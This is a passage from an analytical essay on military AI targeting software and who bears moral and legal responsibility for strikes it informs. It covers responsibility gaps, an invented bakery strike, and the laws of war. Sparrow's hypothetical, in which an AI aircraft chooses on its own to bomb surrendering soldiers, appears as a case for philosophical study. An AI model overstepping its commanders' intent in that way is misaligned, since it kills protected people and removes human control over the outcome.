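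She also borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", people's feeling of inferiority to the products they make. People can improve a computer every year but stay much the same themselves. Anders thought this would tempt them to hand machines difficult decisions and the burden of conscience that comes with those decisions. Like Ringquist and Thompson, Schwarz concludes that soldiers who do this will lose the ability to make such decisions themselves, which she calls de-skilling.

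One of Schwarz's examples is the "ethical governor", a program that the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed for armed robots. Before an attack, it checks the plan against the laws of war and the mission's rules. It then shows the operator whether it permits or forbids firing, and can give a reason, such as a ban on damaging cultural property. Two operators together can override it. Schwarz objects that the program would not detect that it had mistaken a fighter laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that someone had set the permitted level of civilian harm too high. An operator may still assume that its permission settles the whole moral question.

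Operators may still be better off with the program, because a warning about a museum is useful to someone who hadn't noticed the museum. But they may check less for themselves once they have the warnings, as people often do with other automated aids.

Schwarz makes a similar objection to MIT's Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Players made almost 40 million choices about which of two groups a car should kill if its brakes failed. The researchers didn't claim that policy should follow the results, but Schwarz fears that people will confuse a popular choice with a justified one, and that engineers will then treat ethics as a calculation with a best answer. A programmer could build the majority's preference into a weapon without anyone asking whether it was right.

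The evidence for moral de-skilling is thin. Most of the interface research Schwarz cites concerns civilian products, and she acknowledges that there is too little work on military ones. Experiments on automation bias show that people follow bad advice, but not that they get worse at moral reasoning. After years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, the Patriot officers did get worse at tracking aircraft, but that is not a moral skill.

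Researchers could test the idea by comparing officers who had used targeting software for a year with similar officers who hadn't. Both groups would judge the same cases without the software. Some cases should involve an attack that is lawful but hard to justify, like shooting the half-dressed soldier whom Orwell spared. If Schwarz is right, the officers who had used the software should notice fewer reasons to hold back. Even then, regular practice without the software might prevent this decline.

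Her point about perception applies even when people keep their skills. An officer with excellent judgement still can't weigh a fact that the software has left out, unless he learns it elsewhere.

### Systematic killing

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that machines would not kill out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst atrocities were cold and orderly. They accept that armies need procedures, and they say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and killing them efficiently become the main concerns.

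Their most useful example is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had been an executive at Ford and believed that enough data would make war rational and controllable. The Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead, so commanders wanted high body counts. Soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said the system led to "a real incentivizing of death". A patrol could add many deaths to the count by killing a village of farmers and reporting them as guerrillas.

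The body count was a management tool, and it changed what its users were trying to do. This example is a better argument against the idea that tools are neutral than any claim about the nature of AI. An army faces a similar danger today if it judges its targeting centre by how many targets the centre produces.

Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in such killing. Kelman identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

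- **Authorisation:** someone in authority orders or approves the violence, so the person carrying it out no longer feels that the choice is his.
- **Routinisation:** the work becomes a series of small technical tasks, which leaves few moments at which anyone would ask a moral question.
- **Dehumanisation:** people stop seeing the victims as human beings, and those who do the killing also lose their sense of making choices.

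They find all three in the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standards fell as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said he'd had to introduce reforms and remind everyone that "this isn't target practice". An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and saw him only as a "selector", a piece of data they used to track him.

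Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to make each process worse. A computer can seem to have its own authority because it appears neutral and few of its users understand it. Programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the work, and the target is a pattern in the data. They also argue that an autonomous attack violates human dignity even if the missile and the wound are the same as in a drone strike, because the machine can't recognise everything that bears on whether someone deserves to be attacked.

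Their examples show that people can run a system like this without AI, so the examples aren't direct evidence that AI makes it worse. AI does allow more of it, if Kochavi's figures for the rise in Israeli targets are right. But software could also limit killing, for example by blocking any strike whose expected civilian harm exceeded a strict threshold. The laws of war are also a system of fixed rules, and Renic and Schwarz agree that people need them because individual judgement has so often failed. Whether a system increases or limits killing depends largely on what it counts and rewards.

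### Distributed agency

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies human control over weapons, argues that agency in military decisions is distributed, meaning that choices arise from people and machines together. This is a stronger claim than that tools influence their users. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask how much of a decision was the machine's, just as it makes no sense to ask how many of the 600 square metres in a 30-by-20-metre field come from its length.

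In the earlier example, software flagged 12 of 400 vehicles and an officer approved three. The final choice depended on both, since a different program might have flagged 12 other vehicles and a different officer might have approved three others from the same list. Similarly, the sailor who entered the F-14 label on the Vincennes, the computer that displayed it and the officers who trusted it together produced the false picture.

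Distributed agency can mean two things. It may mean only that the choice would have been different with a different person or machine, which is well supported and doesn't require machines to have intentions. Or it may mean that the machine is itself an agent and shares in the choice as a colleague would. This second claim needs a separate argument, because many things affect a choice without being agents, such as a map that leaves out a village, which can lead a general to shell it.

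Targeting software differs from a printed map, although a defender of the tool view could say that distributed agency is just a complicated way of describing a bad map. A printed map stays the same while the general reads it, whereas the software can change its ranking as new data arrives or in response to what the officer asks for. The officer then reacts to the new ranking. To find out why the officer chose a particular target, an investigator would need a record of the whole exchange as well as the final approval.

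### Extending a will or offloading it

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, takes a position between the tool view and its critics. He agrees that machines have no will, but distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which a user offloads it. When a system extends a user's will, the user decides what should happen and the machine carries it out. His example is a thermostat, which adjusts the heating without further instructions while the person who set the temperature remains in control.

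He applies this even to weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks in an area, and has a weapon that can't reliably tell tanks from bulldozers. The commander can choose a short-range version that switches itself off after an hour, launch it at night, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings it must not attack. If five bulldozers work there by day, but at night a single bulldozer is there on only one night in 20, attacking at night reduces the expected number in danger from 5 to 0.05, although the weapon is no more accurate.

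Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to control the policy loop. He compares a commander whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may contain civilians. The soldier controls the grenade, even though he can't control everything it does.

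Wood worries more about decision-support systems. The commander with the anti-tank weapon has to think about the whole attack before he launches it. A user of a support system often sees the machine's recommendation first, and this affects the rest of his thinking. If he also believes the machine judges better than he does, he may defer to it. Wood says a user who defers this way is no longer meaningfully in control, even if he approves every strike. A weapon that attacks without supervision can therefore be more of a tool than a program that only gives advice.

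This usefully corrects the idea that a human in the loop guarantees control. But whether a system extends or replaces a user's will depends on how that person uses it. Wood partly recognises this when he says that design and training can keep a support system from taking over. Maven may extend the will of an officer who asks it for every fuel depot within 50 kilometres, but it may replace the judgement of an officer who asks it what to attack next.

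The two kinds of use can also occur in one attack. If the commander chose the area because a support system had ranked it first, his anti-tank weapon may correctly carry out a decision he didn't really make. Anyone who looked only at the launch would then overestimate his control.

The comparison with a grenade is less convincing. Soldiers know roughly how far a grenade's fragments fly, and the distance is much the same in summer and winter. An image classifier's error rate may change with snow, smoke or a new coat of paint, and its user may not know by how much. Wood does require users to understand a system well enough to foresee its results, and he rules out weapons that keep learning after launch. But he also says that people control even unpredictable systems, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

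His argument also suggests a simple safeguard for support systems. Officers could write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they usually kept their answers afterward. But no one saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether the order made a difference.

### Who may limit a tool's use

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the language model that has been part of Maven. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits in its contract, no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't plan to use Claude for either, but it refused to let a supplier set the limits. When Anthropic refused to drop them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the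 company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

If Claude is a tool like a rifle, the Pentagon has a strong argument against contractual limits on how it uses Claude. A rifle maker doesn't tell soldiers whom they may shoot. In a democracy, elected governments and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and voters can't remove the head of a software company. A contractual limit could also cause trouble during a war if the Pentagon and the company disagreed about what it meant.

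Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its engineers know things about its models' weaknesses that an officer can't learn by using them. Makers of ordinary tools also set limits for this reason, as when a manufacturer states the heaviest load a crane can lift. The US government likewise attaches conditions to the use of many weapons it sells abroad. But those conditions come from a government, and the Pentagon could reasonably say that a private company has less authority to set them.

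Calling Claude a tool therefore doesn't settle who may limit its use. Both sides could agree that Claude has no intentions of its own and that people must answer for what they do with it. The claim that a machine does only what its user decided matters more here, because if it were true, Anthropic would have little to add once an officer had made a lawful decision. But Anthropic's training affects which options Claude suggests, how it describes them and which requests it refuses. An officer who asks for a strike plan gets an answer that depends partly on choices the company made months earlier.

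This supports Anthropic's claim that it shares responsibility for how Claude behaves and has a reason to restrict some uses. It also gives the Pentagon a reason to worry about depending on the company, because Anthropic would still influence military decisions through the model's training even if the contract contained no limits. To reduce that influence, the Pentagon would need to test the model thoroughly, have a say in its training, or be able to switch to another model.

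## Who is morally responsible for a shared decision

When software influences a decision, only the people involved can be morally responsible for it, and each of them may have played only a small part. Some philosophers conclude that an attack can wrongly kill people without anyone being to blame. This is possible but less common than it sounds, because somebody has usually made a careless choice well before the attack. It is harder to say how much blame that person deserves.

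### Blame, answering and repair

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. She had control if she could have changed the outcome by acting differently. A gunner lacks control if an electrical fault fires his gun. He lacks knowledge if he fires on an ambulance that has lost its markings and looks like any army truck, but this excuse fails if he never looked through his binoculars.

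Someone who isn't to blame may still have a duty to answer or a duty to repair. A duty to answer means explaining what happened and why, and a duty to repair means compensating the victims and fixing the cause. Suppose a bus hits a cyclist because a new brake part snaps. The driver did nothing wrong, but she owes investigators a truthful account. The bus company should pay for the cyclist's treatment and check its other buses, even if it maintained this one properly. The manufacturer deserves blame if it skipped a test.

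People use "responsible" in several senses, which causes confusion in arguments about military software. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command because her ship collides with something while she is asleep. Filler concludes that commanders who delegate a task keep the responsibility for it, but adds that the Navy removes captains who fail to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. If she trained her crew badly, she is to blame for that. If she trained them well, the Navy may still want her to answer for the collision, but blaming her for it would be unfair.

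### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer but no person meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines create such gaps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows the relevant facts and has enough control over the machine.
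2. The maker or the operator of an ordinary machine has this control. The instructions tell the operator what the machine will do, and responsibility passes to whoever then uses it. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.
3. A machine that goes on learning while people use it changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
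4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of his examples is a Mars rover that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not tell it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover learned from images it recorded on Mars.

An army can avoid part of this problem by freezing the software before using it. But Matthias also points out that engineers can't tell what a neural network has learned by reading its internal values, the way they can read written rules. They can only test it and watch what it does. He expects the responsibility gap to widen because he thinks society won't give up machines that do tasks no simpler program can do.

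Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. It attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has four steps:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
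2. A fully autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so neither its programmers nor the commander who sends it are responsible for its choices.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody takes responsibility. He adds that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the victims died, and that courts can't prosecute war crimes without someone to accuse. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

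His reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Prosecutors need someone to blame, but relatives who want to know why a man died need an explanation, which a government could give fully and honestly even if nobody had done anything wrong. The argument is therefore strongest for deliberate crimes, like the one in his example, and weaker for ordinary mistakes.

### Testing the candidates

**The programmer.** Sparrow says that if the maker has warned buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, the buyers take on that risk. He also compares programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. This comparison is weak because programmers can choose what a weapon learns from and test it in many simulated attacks before it is used, while parents have much less control over how a child develops. A programmer often can't predict a particular error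 but can predict the kind of error, such as confusing tractors with tanks. She deserves blame if she hides it or never looks for it. If she tests carefully and reports what she finds, she has met most of her obligations.

Sparrow thinks the problem of assigning moral responsibility remains even when a human operator makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see icons that a computer has already labelled as friends or enemies, and have seconds to act on them. If a label is wrong, the pilot may have had no way of knowing.

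A case in *Who is controlling whom* shows how partial an operator's control can be. A terrorist drone that may carry a bomb is flying towards a stadium. Software estimates where defenders could bring it down with little harm to people below and proposes a site, which the operator can confirm or change. He controls where the drone falls, but the estimates depend on population data that he can't check in time. If the data show an occupied apartment block as empty, he isn't to blame for the error, but he would be to blame if he ignored a camera that showed lights in the windows.

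Armies usually hold the commander responsible for what a weapon does, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, which in 2007 included all existing ones. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. His argument depends on this idea of choice, but he admits that he can't say exactly what such a choice consists of. If the weapon only sorts shapes into categories, its "choice" is an output that the commander couldn't predict, and the comparison with artillery still holds.

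Sparrow supports his view by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible. Most people would disagree. An adult who gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village seems more responsible for what happens there because the child can't be fully responsible. The adult may not be guilty of each killing in the same way as if he had ordered it, but he is guilty of something very serious.

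**The machine.** An army could destroy a robot after a war crime, but Sparrow doesn't count this as punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that could make people pity it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that if a robot could suffer like that, its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, and armies would lose their main reason for sending robots instead of people.

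In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises*, Johnson (2026) describes decision-support systems as "active participants" rather than passive tools. Even if this is right, software can take part in a decision without being able to explain itself to a grieving family or owe them anything.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

A commander could close the responsibility gap by agreeing, before he uses a weapon, to take responsibility for whatever it does. This works well for the duties to answer for harm and repair it. A victim's family would know whom to ask, and an officer who expected difficult questions might choose his weapons more carefully. But agreeing to take responsibility can't make him blameworthy for something he could neither foresee nor prevent, so Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment still applies.

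Filler gives a better version of this reply, arguing that a commander may use a system only if he can reasonably foresee its effects, and that any gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. A commander who uses a system he doesn't understand is then to blame for using it, whatever it does.

On this view, investigators should look for blame in the army's earlier decisions, such as how to test the software, where to use it and how much time to give the reviewers. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks a wrong target 2% of the time, and a commander orders 500 attacks with it. Nobody can say beforehand which attacks will go wrong, but the commander knows that about ten will, and he has to justify accepting those ten. The gap in responsibility therefore seems much smaller for the decision to order all 500 attacks than for any single attack.

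Matthias argues that statistics can't settle who is responsible for a machine's mistake, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. He is right that statistics can't predict the individual mistake. But people often blame each other for taking risks whose exact results they couldn't predict, such as speeding past a school.

Blaming people for their earlier choices doesn't account for every mistaken attack. Suppose the enemy changes its trucks and the weapon's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, so that about 50 of the 500 attacks hit wrong targets. The commander knowingly accepted about ten of these, but not the other 40. He is to blame for those 40 only if he should have noticed the change, for example by comparing the first week's results with the tests. If he checked and the change was impossible to detect, perhaps nobody is to blame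 for them.

The blame may also seem too small for the harm. The bombing of surrendering soldiers looks like a deliberate war crime, but the worst any person may have done is deploy a weapon without enough testing. A general who did that is guilty of carelessness, perhaps gross carelessness, and the victims' families could reasonably feel that this doesn't match the crime they suffered.

### The state and the problem of many hands

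Another reply is that the army or the state is responsible even if no individual is. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes the moral agency of individual people, institutions and machines. An institution can adopt rules, learn from mistakes and change its behaviour. It may also have knowledge that none of its members has. If one office holds a list of targets and another holds a map of schools, the army has enough information to tell that a target is a school, even though nobody in either office knows it.

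Holding the state responsible works better for repair than for blame. A state has money and outlasts the people who made the decision, but nobody can put it in prison, and taxpayers who opposed the war help pay its fines. If everyone agrees that "the system" was at fault, a general who told staff to skip a check may keep his job.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to find anyone responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and that account is harder to give for a more complex system.

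Sharing a task can also make each person less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch 90% of wrong targets, while three reviewers working together would each catch only half because they rely on the other two. If their mistakes are independent, the three together miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of wrong targets, compared with 10% for the lone reviewer. When all three miss one, each can truthfully say that two colleagues approved it too. Each may still be fully to blame, just as three people who together push a car onto a railway line are each fully to blame for the crash.

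Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility for shared decisions before they used AI. The Kabul strike involved many people, and no known software nominated the target. Some people conclude that AI creates no new problem, but the existing one does harm, and software can make it worse. Software adds a step that nobody can question in the way an investigator questions an officer. It also brings in developers who may work for a company, outside the chain of command.

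Software could also make the problem easier to deal with. Filler notes that a computer can record what information people saw and which options they rejected, while human decisions under stress leave few traces. He rightly adds that a record is only evidence. Somebody with authority still has to read it, ask questions and act on the answers.

### The people who install the system

Most discussions of responsibility concern the people who build a system and the people who use it. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) draw attention to integrators, who work between these two groups and fit a system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or experts on how people use screens. They tell developers what users need and make sure users understand what the system shows them.

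Some failures happen because nobody does the work of an integrator. Senior American officials once discussed an upcoming military operation in Yemen on Signal, a public messaging app, and added a journalist to the group by mistake. One official had the wrong number saved on his phone after an automatic suggestion to update a contact. The app's encryption worked, and nobody hacked it. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger, because the phone could not check whether a number belonged to the person it was saved under.

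Their article is about decisions to go to war, but the same work matters in targeting. An integrator is often the only person who knows both what the developer said about a program's limits and how staff will use it in practice. This gives her a large share of responsibility, though the job isn't always clearly defined, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that one person may belong to two or all three groups. Integrators may also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. When an enemy acts on a secret message, the people who sent it can tell that their code has failed, but nobody can rerun history to find out whether a computer's advice to start a war was wrong.

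### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what it means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for it, which they apply to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines.

An arrangement passes the tracking test if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If there is a good reason not to attack, such as the presence of children, the attack shouldn't happen, and if that reason disappears, the behaviour should be able to change. The arrangement passes the tracing test if the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

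Neither test requires a person to approve each action, and even approval by three officers does not guarantee that a strike passes either one. A weapon that attacks without approval could pass both if its designers had built it to respond to the right reasons and its user understood it well.

Both the tracking and tracing tests have weaknesses. People disagree about which reasons a system should respond to, and a system that responded perfectly to a cruel commander's aims would hardly be under good control. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since no system responds to every reason. Tracing may lead to someone who understood the danger but could do nothing about it.

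Such tests are also difficult to apply before a system goes into use. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), a guide for Swiss defence buyers that Santoni de Sio helped to write, rates a robot green, amber or red on each of many criteria. The guide warns that it is hard to rate the behaviour of software that learns, or the conditions in which an army will use it. It also says that a green rating isn't permanent, because testing methods improve.

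### A strike on a bakery

An invented case shows how the tests work. A developer builds a program that finds hidden ammunition stores by giving high scores to buildings that heavy trucks visit at night. She trained it on data from a region with a curfew, where only army trucks moved after dark, and her notes warn that she hasn't tested it elsewhere.

An integrator installs the program at a headquarters responsible for a city without a curfew. He reads the warning but leaves it off the already crowded display. An analyst sees a building with a score of 91. She has four minutes, a limit the commander set so that staff could get through a long list. She watches video of trucks arriving and recommends an attack. She could have opened a street map that marks the building as a bakery, but she ran out of time. The commander thinks the score means a 91% chance that the building holds ammunition,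 and approves the attack. The trucks were delivering flour, and the missile kills nine bakers.

The strike fails the tracking test. The best reason not to attack was that the building was a bakery with people working in it. The program gives bakeries and ammunition stores the same score. The analyst would have responded to this reason, but she never learned of it. If the commander had required her to open the map, the arrangement could have met the test on this point without any change to the program.

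The strike barely passes the tracing test, and it does so because of the integrator. The developer understands the program but doesn't know where the army uses it. The commander knows he will have to answer for the attack but misunderstands the score. The integrator has read the developer's warning, knows that the city has no curfew, and can expect people to hold him responsible for a misleading screen. If the developer had never written the warning, the strike might not trace to anyone.

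| | Blame | What they should explain | What they should repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Little, because she disclosed the limit | How she trained and tested the program | Retrain it and warn other buyers |
| **Integrator** | Serious, for leaving out the warning | Why he left it out | Put the warning on the display and train the staff |
| **Analyst** | Little, unless she could have asked for more time | What she saw and checked | Correct the record of the building |
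| **Commander** | Serious, for a time limit that prevented a basic check | Why he approved the attack and set the limit | Stop similar attacks and ask the state to compensate the families |

The commander knew less than the integrator but had more power. Before he set a four-minute limit, he should have asked what the score meant and what the analysts would have to skip. If the integrator had asked for space to show the warning and the commander had refused, most of the integrator's blame would shift to the commander. If the integrator had shown the warning and the analyst had ignored it, the analyst would deserve much more blame.

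There is no responsibility gap in this case, even though the program made a mistake that none of the four expected. A gap could have arisen if the developer had tested the program in a city that had no curfew and happened to have no bakeries, because everyone might then have acted with reasonable care and still killed the bakers.

### Who takes the blame

In practice, people may blame the analyst. Her name is on the recommendation, and an investigator can quickly establish that she didn't open the map. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

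An investigator can check for this by asking what other competent analysts would have done with the same screen and the same four minutes. If eight out of ten would have recommended the attack, replacing this analyst will not prevent the next mistake. Early press reports about the Vincennes blamed the operators, despite the shortcomings of the ship's displays.

An operator can still deserve blame. Someone who has an hour to spare and never opens the map can't excuse herself by pointing to the software. The idea of a crumple zone is a reason to look at what an operator could actually have done, which may have been a lot.

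Critics also worry that software lets leaders feel innocent. Filler describes AI as a possible "moral car wash". When a leader orders an attack after several layers of calculation have produced a confidence score, the violence can seem technically authorised and not fully his own. Afterwards he can say that he lacked the knowledge and control to prevent a mistake, and so keep a clear conscience even if the strike ruins an analyst's career.

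Experiments outside the military give this worry some support. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people deciding how much money to give to someone else could choose to involve an AI, and those who did gave significantly less. People with a more generous outlook were more likely to involve the AI, which makes it less plausible that the difference arose because stingier people chose to use it. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it.

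Scientific American reports that in research published in *Nature*, with thousands of participants, people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to an AI, especially when they could give instructions that didn't explicitly ask for cheating. A commander might similarly demand 1,000 targets by morning without telling anyone to skip the checks. Cheating for money in an experiment is very different from killing in a war, though, and armies train and supervise their officers in ways that might weaken or strengthen the effect.

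Leaders also can't avoid moral responsibility by refusing to use software. Filler argues that a commander accepts avoidable harm to feel morally safe if he knowingly chooses a predictable but less discriminating human process over a system that is more precise and tightly constrained, though less proven.

### How responsible people feel

Psychologists study the sense of agency, which Caspar (2025) describes as the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their outcomes. If software weakens this feeling, people may take less care, even when they are just as responsible as before.

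*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator and decided in 180 trials whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in a third of the trials and clearly wrong in another third. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure but holding fire could put allied troops at risk.

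Participants had 15 seconds in some blocks of trials and 4 seconds in others. In some blocks they also received an AI's recommendation after reading about the situation. After each decision they saw the outcome, then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.22 |
| With AI advice | 69.11 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 |
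| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 |
| Moral dilemmas, 15 seconds | 73.82 |
| Moral dilemmas, 4 seconds | 70.28 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. AI advice lowered the average responsibility rating by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. They attacked in 60% of the dilemmas, compared with 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI advice or time pressure on how often people attacked, so the study doesn't show that feeling less responsible made anyone readier to fire. But they cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of a computer's mistakes when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

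Some systems go beyond advice and remove options from the person choosing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility.

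People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less. This seems reasonable, since they could only accept or reject the AI's choice, and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone. They rejected it in only about 3% of their decisions. They also crashed less often in the first nine emergencies than the other groups did, because the AI always left them the correct action.

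People whose options the AI had cut from six to two felt about as responsible as people with all six. Faas and colleagues take this to mean that designers can remove bad options without making operators feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against false choices. A designer who wanted operators to feel responsible could offer them one sensible action and one useless one. Operators who felt responsible for results they couldn't change would be easier to blame.

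## What law and military policy require, and how it could be met

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, whether a person or a program proposed it. If nobody makes that check, the attacker's state may owe compensation even if none of its officers has committed a crime. Military policies on AI require human judgement but do not specify how much a strike needs. In November 2026, governments at the United Nations gave themselves two more years to work out rules for autonomous weapons. Armed forces could already adopt safeguards against the kinds of failure that led to the Minab strike, and most of these safeguards would take little time during an attack.

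### The duty to check a target

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that a target isn't military, they must call off the attack. Article 52 adds that when in doubt about whether a school, a house or a place of worship serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it does not.

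When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Under this definition, better software can make the duty more demanding. If a program takes a minute to compare last week's satellite picture of a building with one from ten years ago, an officer who skips the comparison has less of an excuse than one who would have needed an hour. Haste is a better excuse when the enemy causes it. A ship's captain with an unknown aircraft five minutes away can't send someone to look at it, but a headquarters that plans 1,000 strikes for one day could usually plan fewer and check more of them.

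A high confidence score from a program doesn't complete the check. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, describes a commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's software with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser. The score is weak evidence about the target unless somebody knows how often recommendations with similar scores have been right in similar places.

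The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts target verification and feasible precautions among these rules. American officials criticised the study's methods, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. The presumption in favour of civilians has been more controversial. The manual rejected it until 2023, when the Pentagon revised the text to require commanders to presume that people and objects were protected unless the available information indicated otherwise.

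### Reviewing software as a weapon

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty is also customary international law. The United States has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974, so the more practical dispute for American forces is over what needs a review.

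Decision-support software that nominates buildings as targets can affect who dies more than a new bomb does, even though it destroys nothing by itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal reviews of such programs compulsory. Armies don't submit their maps and spreadsheets for legal review as weapons, and not all software needs it either. One reasonable rule would require review of any program whose output goes onto a target list, but not of one that orders spare parts.

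A single review may not be enough, because developers keep changing their software. The Cove proposes that Australia publish rules on when a change to the model requires a new review, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of a supplier changing at short notice. If an army replaces one company's language model with another's behind the same interface, the old test results no longer apply. But a full legal review of every minor update would be a mistake, since it could delay fixes for dangerous faults. The army could instead run the same set of test cases after each update and consult lawyers if the results change.

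The Pentagon is trying to shorten some of these reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum under which lawyers should review each weapon that shoots down or disables drones within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher, but it is enough for a weapon that uses an image classifier only if engineers have already tested the classifier in snow, smoke and crowded streets.

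### When nobody has committed a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for most crimes. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the court have held that awareness of a mere risk isn't enough.

In the invented bakery case, the integrator who left out the warning and the commander who set a four-minute limit were both seriously to blame. But neither meant to hit a bakery or knew that the missile would, so a prosecutor couldn't prove that they intentionally attacked civilians.

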